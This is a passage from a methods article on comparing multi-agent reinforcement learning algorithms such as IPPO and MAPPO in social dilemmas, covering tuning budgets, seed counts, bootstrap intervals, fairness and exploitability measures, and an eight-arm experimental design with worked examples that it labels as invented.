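Good practice already existed when many of these papers came out. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms, including IPPO and MAPPO, on 25 tasks. They tuned each algorithm separately in each environment, with three seeds per configuration, then ran the best configuration with five seeds. They tuned on only one task per environment and reused the settings on the others, which puts an algorithm at a disadvantage if its best settings vary between tasks. The experiments took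 138,916 CPU hours, excluding tuning, which helps explain why few groups have done the same.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) notes that papers often omit training times, so readers cannot relate the results to the compute used. The paper measured training times for 11 algorithms, and the table shows some of these times. EMC is an exploration method.

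| Benchmark | MAPPO | HAPPO | QMIX | EMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours | 2 days 4 hours |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | 12 hours | 1 day 1 hour | 1 day 22 hours | 19 days 1 hour |

Within each task, every algorithm had the same number of environment steps. Papoudakis and colleagues instead gave algorithms like PPO, which discard each batch after using it, ten times as many steps as algorithms that store and reuse experience. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different rankings. The issue does not arise when every algorithm compared is a form of PPO.

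Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings with little tuning, and their HAPPO agents had separate networks, while agents trained with each of the other algorithms shared one. The gap between HAPPO and MAPPO therefore cannot be attributed to the update order alone.

Some claims of progress have also not held up against tuned baselines. In offline multi-agent learning, where agents learn from recorded data, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* found that simple, well-implemented baselines matched or beat the claimed best result on 35 of 47 datasets.

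A fair comparison can still be uninformative if the game does not test the component being compared. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 cooperative scenarios, with ten seeds and separate tuning for each scenario. The agents' actions depended on past observations in all 37, but recurrent policies did significantly better than memoryless ones in only 16, so agents can use a component without benefiting from it. They also left MAPPO out of the original Overcooked tasks, because every agent there sees the whole kitchen and a centralised critic adds nothing. Anyone testing a centralised critic in a social dilemma should first check that the agents' views differ.

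Comparing only completed runs also favours a method that crashes more often. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters and Liu (2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating AI agents, and none reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped.

### Seeds, averages and intervals

Two runs of the same algorithm that differ only in their random seed can end in different equilibria. Suppose two methods play a harvesting game in which full cooperation yields about 300 and defection about 70. Each method has eight runs with these invented scores.

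| Method | Scores, sorted | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68, 70, 72, 296, 300, 302, 304, 308 | 215 | 242.5 |
| B | 200, 204, 208, 210, 212, 214, 218, 222 | 211 | 211 |

The two methods have nearly equal mean scores, but A cooperates fully in five runs and collapses in three, and none of its runs scores near 215. B reaches a mediocre outcome in every run. A is the better choice for a user who can train several times and keep the best policy, while a user who can train only once might prefer B.

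A bootstrap interval measures the uncertainty of the mean. We draw eight scores at random from the eight results, with repeats allowed, and compute their mean. We repeat this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the means. It runs from about 130 to 275 for A and from 206 to 216 for B. A's wide interval is a warning, but it does not show that the scores form two clusters.

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for summarising results across many games, after rescaling each game's scores. In that setting, it stops one game with huge scores from dominating the average, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's.

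In a single social dilemma, the IQM can leave out the runs that matter. If only two of A's eight runs had defected, its IQM would be about 300, the same as for a method that always cooperates. The IQM's interval is also wider than the mean's. For A, it extends from about 70 to just over 300, because some resamples contain at least six defecting runs and others at least six cooperating ones.

For results across several games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately. In their tests on 26 Atari games, ten runs per game gave reliable intervals and three gave intervals that were too narrow. They warn that the bootstrap is less useful for one game with few runs. They also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each value. For A, this curve would be flat at 62.5% between 72 and 296, so the two clusters would be easy to see.

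In a social dilemma, the simplest remedy is to plot every run and report how many cooperate, using a threshold chosen in advance. Method A cooperates in five of eight runs, and the exact 95% interval for its cooperation rate is 24% to 91%. This result is consistent with both a method that usually defects and one that nearly always cooperates. If a method defects in one run in ten, the chance of seeing no defection is 35% with ten seeds and 59% with five.

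A fair comparison also scores every method at the same point in training. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little data, came from a scoring procedure that takes a maximum. Under the same procedure, an older algorithm, DER, scored far above those results. In a social dilemma, taking a maximum would make agents that cooperate for a while and then stop look like reliable cooperators. Averaging scores over the last part of training avoids this.

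### Measures for games with separate interests

The protocol Gorsane and colleagues propose is for teams, where one return measures everyone's success. Even for teams, return can miss part of what happened. In one task in *Coordination Matters* (2026), going from three agents to five lowered the return of IPPO and MAPPO but raised their throughput and the number of conflicts between agents. When agents have separate interests, a fair comparison needs at least four other measures alongside return.

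- **Each agent's return**, or at least the lowest, because a high total can hide an agent that gets nothing.
- **Equality**, usually 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The coefficient adds up the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of returns and divides by 2N times the total return. It is meaningless when returns are negative or all zero, as they can be in Coins or Clean Up.
- **Sustainability**, the average time step at which agents collect rewards. If agents exhaust a resource early, it is low.
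- **Exploitability**, which compares what the agents and a co-player earn when that co-player learns the best reply to them.

The next table applies the first three to two invented methods in a four-player harvesting game with 1,000 steps. Under method C, the players earn 10, 20, 130 and 140, and 240 of the 300 apples come from the first half of the episode. Under method D, they earn 60, 65, 65 and 70, and the apples come in evenly over time.

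| Measure | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 300 | 260 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 60 |
| Equality | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Sustainability | 350 | 500 |
| Collective return after 1,500 steps, at the second half's rate | 360 | 390 |

C wins on collective return and D wins on everything else. If the episode lasted 1,500 steps, D would win on collective return too, so which method looks more productive depends on the episode length.

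SocialJax reports a similar reversal in Harvest: Open. IPPO with common reward earned 420 and altruistic SVO agents earned 255, but the SVO agents left about 38 apples on the map and the IPPO agents about 24. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents sometimes leave apples for others, which lowers the total harvest. The number of apples left is a poor measure of success on its own, because agents that pick nothing would score highest.

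Such measures can help explain a gap in return. In Clean Up, IPPO earned far more with reward exchange than with common reward, although the agents cleaned about the same number of river tiles (107 and 110). The difference must come from when and where they cleaned or how well they picked the apples.

Exploitability can reverse a ranking more sharply. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier examples, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1. A "late reciprocator" defects for ten rounds, cooperates in round 11 and then copies its co-player's previous move. Its best-responding co-player defects for ten rounds, cooperates through round 99 and defects in the last round, so the late reciprocator earns 10 × 1 + 89 × 3 − 1 = 276, or 2.76 per round.

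| Policy | Payoff per round against a copy | Payoff against the best responder | Best responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | −1.00 | 5.00 |
| Late reciprocator | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.82 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unconditional cooperators score highest in self-play and lowest against a best responder. A co-player that switches to the best reply gains 2.00 against unconditional cooperation, 0.02 against the second policy and 0 against constant defection. Ranking policies by this gain alone would put constant defection first, so a fair comparison must also report each policy's own payoff.

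In larger games, researchers can estimate exploitability by freezing the trained agents and training a new PPO agent in place of one of them to maximize its own payoff. The new agent may not find the best response, so the estimate is a lower bound.

### An eight-arm design

Three choices define most versions of IPPO and MAPPO in this field: a local or centralised critic, individual or common reward, and shared or separate networks. Testing every combination takes eight arms, each a version of the algorithm with its own tuning and runs.

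| Arm | Critic | Reward | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local | Individual | Shared |
| 2 | Local | Individual | Separate |
| 3 | Local | Common | Shared |
| 4 | Local | Common | Separate |
| 5 | Centralised | Individual | Shared |
| 6 | Centralised | Individual | Separate |
| 7 | Centralised | Common | Shared |
| 8 | Centralised | Common | Separate |

Arm 1 is the usual selfish IPPO, and arm 7 is MAPPO as Yu and colleagues defined it for teams. In arms 5 and 6, the critic predicts a separate value for each agent, which keeps the rewards individual. Networks shared between agents receive the agent's identity as input. All arms use the same recurrent layer, discount factor, episode length, number of environment steps and co-players.

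The new method becomes a ninth arm, built on whichever of the eight it resembles most. For example, a method that adds a fairness bonus to each agent's own reward, and otherwise uses a local critic and shared networks, is closest to arm 1 and should differ from it only in the bonus.

Each arm gets the same budget:

1. Try 20 randomly drawn configurations with three seeds each, or 60 runs.
2. Run the best configuration with ten new seeds, as Rudolph and colleagues did.
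3. Train one exploiting agent against the frozen agents from each of the ten final runs.

That makes 80 runs per arm and 720 for nine arms, of which 540 are for tuning. Guo and colleagues took under three hours per run on Coins. At that speed, the whole design would take at most 90 days on one graphics processor, or about 11 on eight. Each game needs its own set of runs, and one game is not enough. For general-sum research, Rutherford and colleagues recommend at least a grid-world prisoner's dilemma and a grid-world version of matching pennies. A stag hunt would be a useful addition, because better learning could change the result there without any change in incentives.

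Each question has its own contrast between arms.

| Question | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Does a centralised critic change what selfish agents do? | 5 against 1, and 6 against 2 |
| Does it help agents that share a goal? | 7 against 3, and 8 against 4 |
| How much does removing the conflict of interest gain? | 3 against 1, 4 against 2, 7 against 5, and 8 against 6 |
| Do separate networks help? | 2 against 1, 4 against 3, 6 against 5, and 8 against 7 |
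| What does the new method add? | 9 against 1 |
| Does it do better than simply sharing rewards? | 9 against 3 |

Many papers that compare MAPPO with IPPO in effect compare arm 7 with arm 1. These arms differ in both the critic and the reward, so comparing them answers none of these questions.

The effect of a centralised critic needs to be reported separately for selfish agents and for agents with a common goal. For example, if the collective return rises from 70 in arm 1 to 72 in arm 5, and from 300 in arm 3 to 360 in arm 7, the centralised critic adds 2 for selfish agents and 60 for agents with a common goal. The average gain, 31, is far from the effect on either group. If the choice of networks makes little difference, researchers can pool the two contrasts in a row, which doubles the number of final runs on each side from 10 to 20.

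A method that uses co-players' rewards should also be compared with IPPO with reward exchange, which adds a tenth arm and 80 runs. This is because a method could beat arms 1 and 3 and still do worse than a simple mixture of the two, as SVO did in Clean Up.

### A smaller version

When compute is limited, it is better to drop an experimental arm than to run fewer seeds, because fewer seeds make every comparison less reliable, while dropping an arm leaves only one question unanswered.

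The smallest useful design compares IPPO with individual reward, IPPO with common reward, and the new method. All three share networks. If the new method has a centralised critic, both baselines should have one too. Each arm needs 40 runs (ten configurations on two seeds each, ten final seeds, and ten exploiting agents). The total is 120 runs, a sixth of the full design.

This version tests whether the new method beats selfish learning and reward sharing, but not what the critic or network sharing contributes. With only ten configurations per arm, it is also more likely to miss good settings for the baselines. Plotting each baseline's best score against the number of configurations tried would help reveal this. If the curve is still rising at the tenth configuration, the baseline needs more tuning before concluding that the new method beats it.
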